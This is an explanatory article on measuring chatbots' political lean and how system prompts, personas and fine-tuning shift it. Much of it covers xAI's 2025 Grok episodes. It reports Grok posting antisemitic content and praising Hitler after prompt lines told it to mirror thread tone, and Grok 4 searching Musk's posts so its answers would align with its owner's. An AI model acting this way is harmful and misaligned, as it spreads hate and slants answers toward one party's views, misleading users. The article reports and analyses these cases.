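# How prompts and fine-tuning change a chatbot's politics, and whether such politics can be its own

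## What a chatbot's political lean is and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Their answers to political questions often favour one side. A model's *political disposition* is its tendency to give answers that lean one way on political questions under stated conditions. Its *default disposition* is the lean it shows with no standing instructions, assigned character or added context.

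In July 2025 the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and AI companies have since tuned their models against various tests of neutrality, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. It is not obvious what these tests measure. The same model can lean heavily when it has thirty words to answer in and hardly at all when it has three hundred, so the words "under stated conditions" are the most important part of the definition.

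### How an answer comes about

Four things feed into a political answer, and only two of them change the model itself.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusts its weights (the billions of stored numbers that turn input into output) after each error. This produces a base model, which can continue a socialist or libertarian pamphlet but answers questions poorly, so its political lean is hard to establish. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave political quizzes to five base models. On average, 42% of their responses contained no usable answer, and Rozado called the results inconclusive.

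Post-training turns the base model into a helpful assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, and often on ratings of its answers by people or other models, which changes its weights again. Many researchers suspect that the default lean comes largely from this stage, because the model picks up the raters' preferences. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) mention this possibility in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, but it is hard to say more without a reliable measure of base models' political lean. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, also changes the weights.

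The system prompt is text that the operator of a service places before the conversation. Users usually don't see it, and the model treats it as instructions for the whole conversation. The user's own message comes next. Both affect the answer by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. Neither changes the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same ones.

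A chatbot asked about the death penalty has learned the arguments for and against in pre-training, and post-training may have taught it to set them out evenly. A system prompt that allows only thirty words leaves room for one or two of them. The user's wording also sways the answer, as when someone asks how anyone can defend such barbarity. OpenAI's researchers found this effect in their own models, which stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

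### Quizzes, surveys and judges

Researchers have most often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001. Respondents read 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and choose one of four replies to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the replies gives two scores from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

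The exact weighting is proprietary, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a formula to the scores. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social one, while the last, about restrictions on monopolies, counts towards neither. Each economic item carries more weight because there are fewer of them. Going from one extreme reply to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 points on the social score for a social item. They also found that a model that answers at random, or always picks the first option, scores near the centre once researchers shuffle the options and average the results. A score near zero may therefore come from a moderate model or from one that is barely responding to the propositions.

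*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz as a consistent and workable way to compare many models, while conceding that a fixed set of answers loses much of what a model might write. That defense seems fair when the aim is to measure a change. A quiz that misjudges a model's lean can still detect a shift in it, provided the intervention has not altered how the model handles the answer options.

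Opinion surveys offer better questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of survey questions for probing models, on the grounds that pollsters have already chosen the topics and worded the questions carefully, and many people have already answered them. Questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, have the same advantages. A researcher can compare a model's answers with those of Democrats, pensioners or the whole country. However, a survey is not a test of neutrality. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has argued that either the spread of public opinion or the zero point of a quiz is neutral.

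A question that works on people can also fail on a model. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates reliability, whether repeated measurement gives the same result, from validity, whether the instrument measures what it is meant to measure. Refusals are also a problem, because a model can give the same answer whenever it responds and still refuse a large share of the question's rewordings. Models are most likely to refuse sensitive questions.

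The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a judge, usually a second model, label the result. Judges are good at deciding whether a text agrees with a proposition but bad at placing a text on the political spectrum. On the first task, Rozado's judge matched human labels 93% of the time for chat models. On the second, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classed neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Judges can also apply different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which checks its Claude graders against GPT-5, reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed although one had not engaged with the request.

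Some graders score how biased an answer is, but not whether it leans left or right. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) includes a grader of this kind in its test. It checks for five faults, including dismissing the user's viewpoint, voicing political opinions as the model's own and covering one side more fully. The technology news site The Decoder reported that its scores run from 0 for objective to 1 for strongly biased.

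People can also judge a chatbot's slant. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had Americans rate the slant of the replies. The study collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

### Why a menu and a free answer can disagree

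Multiple choice makes models easy to compare, but it encourages acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. For this reason, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses open answers alongside a five-point scale. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the classic demonstration of how much answers can differ between the two formats. It puts the same 62 propositions to models in several formats.

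The researchers first offered the four replies without requiring the models to choose one. Every model then gave many replies that the quiz could not count. Three of the four GPT models gave no countable replies, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave uncountable replies to about a quarter of the items. In a sample of 100 uncountable replies, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% presented arguments for both sides. Telling a model to pick one option eliminates these sensible replies, but the researcher then scores a position that the model would not have taken without that instruction.

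Next, Röttger and colleagues removed the multiple-choice answers and had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar, still with an instruction to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5, and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in prose. No proposition changed in the opposite direction. On the economic scale, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes, and slightly more of Mistral's, were from left to right. Because the changes were all from agreement to disagreement, they look more like acquiescence in the multiple-choice version, or a habit of arguing against things in essays, than a second set of political views further right than the quiz suggests.

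Wording affected the scores even when the prompt listed the possible answers. When the researchers asked Mistral how it "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score went from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. Such differences were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020.

Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that models later than GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B would be steadier, but scores still vary with the test's set-up, at least in small open models. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, phrasing, answer format and other settings. Phrasing, language and format all changed the scores significantly, and having a model reason in free text before choosing changed them too. They recommend averaging over many set-ups and reporting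 the spread. Röttger and colleagues prefer to test models in the use that matters and to limit their claims to a particular model in a particular setting.

Some of this instability may come from how answers are scored. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared three prompting methods and had two annotators examine 30 cases in which the methods disagreed, which gave 90 assessments. Only three involved a mistake by the judge model. Twenty-two involved weak or hedged agreement or disagreement, which one method can score as stronger than it is and another as weaker. A model with a mild view can therefore look erratic because the scoring has no category for mild views.

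### A simple lean score

The simplest summary of a set of labelled answers is the share that lean right minus the share that lean left:

lean score = (right-leaning answers − left-leaning answers) ÷ all answers

The score runs from −1, where every answer leans left, to +1, where every answer leans right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers: 60 lean left, 30 are neutral and 10 lean right. Its lean score is (10 − 60) ÷ 100, or −0.5. When the same questions are asked again with an added instruction, 10 answers lean left, 20 are neutral and 70 lean right, so the new score is +0.6. The *shift* is the score after the intervention minus the score before it, here 0.6 − (−0.5) = +1.1.

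Different sets of answers can produce the same score. Fifty left-leaning and fifty right-leaning answers give a score of 0, and so do a hundred neutral ones. Researchers also need a rule for refusals, because counting them as neutral pulls the score towards zero, while leaving them out does not.

### Where current models stand

The most widely reported recent test is The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them* (June 2026). The newspaper asked six models political questions and labelled each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the full breakdown of these labels for four of the models, and the lean scores are derived from that breakdown.

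| Model | Left only | Both sides | Right only | Lean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% | −0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% | −0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% | −0.07 |

Gemini and Grok tie because Gemini nearly always gave both sides, while Grok usually gave one side but varied which. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time. It also reports that Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, leaned left twelve times as often as right.

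A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, suggests that much of the lean the Post measured came from the test rather than the models. The Post had used a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and called the answer an "essay". With that prompt, the replication got figures close to the Post's. Without the word limit, GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 62%, and without any system prompt it fell to 34%. Some questions also paired a mainstream position with a fringe one, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. When the replication kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party's supporters took their side's expected answer, the left-only share was 15.8%, and 81.1% of answers gave both sides. If the remaining 3% or so leaned right, the lean score moved by +0.64,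 from −0.77 to about −0.13. No instruction contained a political word, though part of the shift comes from the change of questions. For Claude, the left-only share fell to zero.

GPT-5.5 may still lean left, because an answer can mention both sides and favour one. The same author had two newer models rescore the answers for any preference at all. They rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers as leaning at least somewhat left, most of them moderately, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Using models to score models' answers is not ideal, but the author checked samples by hand and the two judges mostly agreed. GPT-5.5 does appear to lean left, though 80% is probably a poor estimate of the size of that lean.

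Stray and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. They took 200 prompts from real Reddit posts on 20 American issues, and 7,434 people rated their approval of the answers from 0 to 1 without knowing which model had written them. GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.72 with people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 with people on the conservative side, a gap of −0.12 (conservative approval minus liberal approval). The gap was about −0.10 for Llama, −0.07 for Gemini, −0.06 for Claude and −0.01 for Grok. Once again, Grok's average was near zero because its leans on different issues offset each other. It leaned liberal on abortion and universal basic income, and conservative on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Liberals approved of Grok's answers less than any other model's, and conservatives approved of them no more than GPT's.

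Changing the task can change the ranking. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues from the 2026 Swedish election. GPT usually produced balanced text on 77 of them, although it usually argues one side when it writes thirty words. Grok usually wrote in favour of the proposition on 50, which does not in itself indicate a left or right lean because the propositions vary in political direction.

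Several studies have found that chatbots lean left, though the result can depend on the test. Motoki et al. (2023) reported that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain, but AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* cites Colin Fraser's finding that reversing the order of the questions made the answers side with Republicans most of the time. The 24 chat models Rozado tested averaged −3.69 on the economic scale of the Political Compass and −4.19 on the social one, yet most of them came out as centrist on another quiz, the Nolan Test. In the 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, readers from both parties saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, notes that xAI's models ranked second only to OpenAI's in perceived left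 lean. Studies disagree most about xAI's Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that places it with the left-leaning majority and another that finds it the only right-leaning model of eight. These could both be right, because xAI has repeatedly rewritten Grok's instructions. Brookings, the Washington think tank, gave quizzes to seven chatbots for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* and found that they had generally not changed in response to Washington's shifting politics, with Grok the one noticeable exception.

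### Four questions to ask of any shift

When someone reports having shifted a model's politics, it helps to ask how large the shift is, how many topics it affects, whether it lasts after the input that caused it is removed, and how easily it can be undone.

The size of a shift in a model's score means little without a comparison. If paraphrasing a prompt moves a model two points on the Political Compass, a two-point shift under a persona is weak evidence that the persona had an effect. A model trained on political text should be compared with one trained on the same amount of unrelated text, because Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that fine-tuning moved scores whether or not the text was political. The limits of the scale also matter. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model at −0.5 can move 1.5 to the right but only 0.5 to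 the left, so unequal shifts do not by themselves prove that it resists moving in one direction.

An average score doesn't show how many topics a shift affects. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights but leaned left on many other subjects, which The Decoder interpreted as a sign of deliberate intervention on particular topics. Cross-topic generalisation, in which a change spreads to topics the training examples never mentioned, is different and more interesting. Political views on different topics need not go together. Among the people Stray and colleagues surveyed, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative divide.

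A researcher can test whether a shift lasts by removing the input that caused it and asking again in a new conversation. A shift caused by a system prompt should disappear, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning does change them, so its effect should remain in the new conversation.

An operator can undo a shift caused by a system prompt in seconds by deleting the line responsible, and a developer who kept the old weights can undo fine-tuning almost as fast by restoring them. Somebody who has only the fine-tuned model has to train it again or work around the shift, though an instruction may be enough for that. When Stray and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to write a short paragraph for each side and close by acknowledging the trade-offs, the gap between conservative and liberal approval shrank from −0.12 to −0.01. The instruction didn't change the model's weights,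 so the old gap should return when the instruction is removed.

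## System prompts: what Grok's 2025 changes showed

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available as an app and as an account on the social network X. Elon Musk owns both companies. Anyone can tag the account in a post and get a public reply. In mid-2025 xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt several times, sometimes soon after a complaint from Musk. From May it published versions of the prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders could compare the wording with Grok's answers. The New York Times tested earlier versions of the prompt on a fixed set of questions.

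### How a system prompt acts

A language model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one sequence of text, and the probability of each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) depends on everything before it. If s is the system prompt, c the conversation so far, and w₁, w₂, w₃ the words of the reply, then

P(reply) = P(w₁ | s, c) × P(w₂ | s, c, w₁) × P(w₃ | s, c, w₁, w₂) × …

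where the bar means "given". The system prompt appears in every factor. An instruction to distrust the media can therefore affect a reply about gun control from its first word, even if nobody in the conversation has mentioned the media. The weights, which the prompt leaves alone, determine how much each factor depends on s. Once the operator deletes s, it drops out of every factor in the next conversation.

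The system prompt has authority because models are trained to rank it above the user's message. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order: the model's developer comes first, then the company that builds a product on the model, then the user. The developer and the company can each add instructions. Models don't always follow this ranking, since they often lose track of complicated instructions in long conversations.

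The same words can have a different effect in the system prompt than in a user's message. Neumann and colleagues gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. The study didn't measure political lean, but it suggests that experiments which put political instructions in the user's message may not predict what an operator can achieve with a system prompt.

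Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, ran a controlled test on Grok. They edited a copy of Grok 4's published prompt to give the model a conservative Christian worldview. They then asked both versions the same open questions several times and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted the prompt as changed if the two sets of answers differed more than random reshuffling of the answers would explain. The test detected a change in all 37 comparisons that used the edited prompt and in none of the 13 that compared the original with itself.

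In another of their experiments, the system prompt made a model believe in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention the belief. The test still detected the change from answers to general political questions in 185 of 186 cases across GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so the instruction affected answers well outside its own subject. But the test is so sensitive that typing errors in a prompt can trigger it, and it doesn't measure how far answers moved or in which direction.

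### From February to July 2025

The first episode was small. In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said the company had reversed the change, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

The May episode was much more visible. According to an xAI statement that Gizmodo quotes, somebody made an unauthorised change to the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that the country is organising the killing of white farmers. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide'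 Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change, which it said had bypassed the company's review process. The company then promised to publish its prompts.

The instruction seems to have had more control over the topic of Grok's replies than over their conclusions. In one reply that Czopek quotes, Grok ignored a question about a baseball pitcher's pay and called the genocide claim "highly debated", but then added that South African courts and officials had rejected it. Kröger and Barkett point out that xAI never released the altered prompt, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it included an instruction to take a position on the claim.

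In June Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. The change came on 6 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). One new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

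Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. Grok had given one of them a partisan, though not extremist, answer, saying that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and citing the conservative Heritage Foundation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes, praised Hitler and adopted the name of a Nazi video-game character. Some users goaded it into going further. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day and stopped the bot's text replies on X.

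### Which lines caused the antisemitic posts?

The line that xAI had just added and then removed seemed the obvious cause of the posts. NPR reported that they appeared to stem from it. The programmer Simon Willison, in *14 posts tagged "grok"*, also gave it as a best guess on 10 July, together with the line about media bias. This explanation is simple, and the dates roughly fit, since the posts came two days after the change.

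xAI gave a different explanation on the night of 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated code that sits between X and the model. The update accidentally added a block of old instructions to the ones Grok was already receiving, and it stayed live for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which researchers remove part of a system and check whether the behaviour goes away. It blamed three lines from the old block:

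- one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one that told it to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its response;
- one that told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

The line about politically incorrect claims was not among them.

The second line could do the most damage. When Grok replies on X, the conversation c in the formula above includes posts from the thread, and an instruction to reflect their tone makes the reply depend on them even more. In a thread about gardening this produces a chatty answer, but in a thread full of abuse it makes abuse more likely. The third line has a similar effect, because the model learned from human writing how people reply to one another, and people who reply in a hostile thread often join in. The first line weakens whatever would otherwise have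 held the model back. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next user who tags it gives it an even more hostile text to match. xAI likewise said that the lines had made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered in the same thread.

None of the three lines takes a position on any political issue. They might leave Grok's default disposition unchanged and still produce extreme replies, because they let whoever writes the thread set the politics of the answer. A researcher who asked the same model survey questions in fresh conversations could miss the problem.

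The timing supports xAI's account slightly better than the rival explanation. The "politically incorrect" line had been live since Sunday, but the extremist posts came on Tuesday, after the old instructions went live. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, found the line back in Grok 4's prompt on 11 July, and there was no second outbreak on the same scale, though Grok 4 was a new model and xAI had said it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted. The line can hardly have caused the extremist posts on its own.

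However, xAI was investigating itself, and an accident with old code is a less embarrassing finding than a bad editorial decision. Its statement gave no figures for how much each line of the prompt contributed. Outsiders couldn't look up the line about not being afraid to offend, because it doesn't appear in the prompt history that xAI had published, as Willison (2025) notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users, which fits less well with the explanation that Grok was mirroring users.

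The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, raised a more basic objection. He argued that it is credulous to blame the prompt alone, because a tweak to the system prompt cannot push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. His claim about other models is probably too sweeping, but he seems right that the prompt was not the only cause. A prompt can only raise the probability of text that the weights already allow. Musk more or less conceded this when he wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In June he had also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and received many false ones, according to Czopek. It is unclear whether Grok had been trained on any of them by July. The same three lines might have had much less effect on a model trained harder to resist them.

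xAI addressed some of these weaknesses in the prompts it published after the apology. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI told Grok to assume bias in posts by X users as well as in the media. Politically incorrect claims now needed "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Grok could ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a restrictive format on a subjective political question. It was also told to avoid engaging directly with people trying to provoke it.

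### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Soon after its release on 9 July, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering a controversial question, though no published instruction called for this.

Willison reproduced this on his first attempt by asking, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." In its visible reasoning, Grok stated that it had no personal opinions and that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence". It searched for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's run, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

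The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked "who should one support" instead of "who do you support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and wrote a long comparison with a table of arguments for each side. Only the "you" wording, which asks for Grok's own opinion rather than a recommendation, led it to search for Musk's views. These were single runs, so we can't tell from them how often each wording produces these results.

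Other people saw Grok 4 search for Musk's views on other subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but reports that a question about the best type of mango prompted no such search. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that Grok 4 frequently consulted Musk's positions, including on whether to colonise Mars.

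The system prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a controversial question needed a search. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's views anyway because the prompt identified it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and it had learned that Musk owns xAI. When a question asked for its opinion, it therefore turned to his. xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. It said that when asked what it thinks, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so as to align itself with the company.

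If this is right, a line in the prompt with no political content led Grok to base its answers on a political source. An auditor checking the prompt for partisan instructions would have found nothing to explain those answers.

xAI tried to correct the habit with more instructions. A comment in the prompt, which The Decoder dates to 13 July, noted that following its developers' public statements was not the desired policy for "a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later the company added a line saying that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI. The comment suggests that xAI saw the weights as the real source of the problem and the prompt as a stopgap.

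The same week produced an exception to the rule that a system prompt stops affecting a chatbot once the operator deletes it. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the 8 July posts and gave the name from the meme. The old instructions were gone and the model was new, but a web search could still bring traces of the posts into the conversation. xAI responded by adding another instruction, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

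### The New York Times replay

In September 2025 The New York Times published an analysis that compared the prompts directly. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters put 41 political questions from NORC to Grok through its API, the interface that lets programmers send text straight to a model. Each run used one of xAI's earlier system prompts. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that the newspaper analysed thousands of responses.

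The table combines results from The Decoder and from heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

| Version | Instruction | Reported answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Before the "politically incorrect" line | Declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Give "politically incorrect" answers | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
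| 8 July | xAI withdraws that instruction after the antisemitic posts | Moved sharply left overall; called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
| 11 July | Act more independently and do not blindly trust mainstream media | Moved right on most questions; gave the number of genders as two |

On 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers again.

Grok's answers about violence show that a prompt can change a factual claim as well as an opinion. Several studies support Grok's statement in June that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier. Although the 6 July prompt included an instruction that claims be well substantiated, Grok then suggested the opposite, referring to "data and analysis".

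By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData quotes the newspaper's own wording on this, while The Decoder's summary says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics. The leftward shift is more surprising, because it means the prompts moved those answers in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted. heise reports that the gap between subject areas grew.

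The number of answers that moved right is, on its own, weak evidence of a push to the right. Suppose that 22 of the 41 answers moved right, 14 moved left and 5 stayed put, which fits the reported proportions. If every answer that moved had been equally likely to go either way, at least 22 of the 36 would have gone right about one time in eight. The count also doesn't show how far any answer moved. The division by subject is more convincing, because random changes would not move answers on economic questions one way and answers on social questions the other. The sequence of reversals is also more convincing, since answers moved left when xAI withdrew an instruction and right again when it added new ones.

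Nobody has established why the social answers moved left. One possibility is that an instruction to think independently contains no political position, so the answers depend on the model's weights, which may produce left-leaning answers on abortion or discrimination. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control", eWeek reports.

More specific interventions may work better. In July Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it. By the next morning Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a favourite subject of Musk's. Correcting one answer at a time gives the owner more control over that answer, but it doesn't consistently change the model's politics.

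The Times also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, though ChatGPT itself leans left. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant comes from deliberate editorial choices. That seems right for the difference between the two versions, although xAI presumably did not choose the leftward movement on abortion.

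### What the replay isolates

In a replay, researchers run several old prompts on a single model. The weights and questions stay constant, so any difference beyond ordinary random variation must come from the prompts. Users who compared Grok's public answers on 6 July and 11 July could not isolate the prompt's effect in this way, because Grok 4 had replaced Grok 3 in between. Replays are good evidence that short, easy edits to a prompt can shift political answers within days, and that reversing the edits can shift them back.

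The results still come from the model that the researchers used. An old prompt may have had a different effect on the weights it originally ran with, so rerunning it recreates Grok's instructions at a given date but not necessarily Grok's behaviour.

It also depends on having the right text. The replay used prompts on record, but xAI never released the altered prompt from May, and the line about not being afraid to offend was missing from its published history. A replay of the public prompts would therefore leave out the instructions that led to the year's two most notorious episodes. This problem may be continuing. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) mentions that researchers studying Grok's choice of election candidates found extra, unseen instructions in some requests.

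The Times's test also lacked live threads. A survey question in a fresh conversation has no angry posts above it for the model to imitate, so even the full set of instructions from 8 July might have looked fairly harmless in that test. Search also makes Grok's answers hard to reproduce. Grok 4's answer on Israel depended on which posts it retrieved, and a researcher who runs the same prompt months later will retrieve different ones, or none if the search tool is off.

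A replay on one model cannot detect political changes introduced by a new model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same conversations about abortion, in which users described themselves as liberal or conservative to varying degrees. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and to the first message that pressed it for one. Grok 4.3 was more likely to respond to conservatives, and the content of the answers differed significantly between the two releases. The study could not determine whether xAI intended these changes or they were a side effect of other training decisions.

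## Persona instructions: speaking as someone else

xAI's prompts told Grok how to treat sources and provocations, but Grok still answered as Grok. A persona instruction changes the speaker. It tells the model to answer as a nurse from Ohio, say, or as a conservative economist, and the model has to work out what such a person would think about trade unions or the death penalty. Operators use personas to give a chatbot a character, and researchers use them to simulate survey respondents. Many of these instructions have no political purpose, but they can move political answers anyway.

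### From descriptions to a map

The experiment behind *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* shows the usual method on a very large scale:

1. Take a short description of a person. The researchers used 200,000 from PersonaHub, a collection of synthetic profiles that includes a historian from Ankara and a Sri Lankan athletics coach.
2. Give the model the description and one of the 62 Political Compass propositions, and ask it to respond from that person's perspective.
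3. Allow only the four standard replies. The software blocks all other text, so the model cannot refuse or hedge.
4. Turn the 62 replies into one point on the compass, repeat for every description, and plot the points.

One round takes 12.4 million answers per model. The researchers ran three rounds on each of seven open models, first with the plain descriptions and then with each of two political labels added, for a total of about 260 million answers.

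With the plain descriptions, most points for every model fell in the left-libertarian quadrant. To measure the spread, the researchers laid a grid over the compass and counted the squares that contained at least one persona:

coverage = occupied squares ÷ all squares

The four small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, covered between 14% and 35% of the compass. The three large ones, with 70 billion or more, covered between 37% and 49%. Coverage also rose with size within model families, from 35% to 49% for Llama 3.1 and from 14% to 37% for Qwen2.5.

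A single persona is enough to fill a square, so coverage mostly reflects how far the unusual personas land from the rest. On average, personas were no further from the centre of the cloud in the larger Llama (1.45 points) than in the smaller one (1.52 points). In the larger model, most personas seem to have stayed close together while a minority landed much further out.

A persona's occupation and interests mattered too. Personas connected with history tended to land to the left of a model's average, and those connected with business to the right. The researchers had added no political labels in this round, although some of the original descriptions contained political words. Much of the difference came from a few economic propositions. For example, history personas were more likely to agree that land shouldn't be a commodity, and business personas were less likely to. An operator who tells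 a chatbot to sound like a business adviser may therefore also shift its political answers somewhat to the right.

### Adding a political label

In the other two rounds, the researchers put "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" in front of each description, as in "a right leaning authoritarian retired Olympic athlete". The table shows the average shift from the plain descriptions, on scales from −10 to +10. Positive numbers are shifts to the economic right or towards the authoritarian end.

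| Model | Right-authoritarian label: economic | Right-authoritarian label: social | Left-libertarian label: economic | Left-libertarian label: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
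| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, and it moved the large ones about seven points on the social scale. The left-libertarian label had much less effect on the large models, probably because most personas already gave left-libertarian answers without it. A small check on GPT-5.1, with 100 personas, found the same asymmetry.

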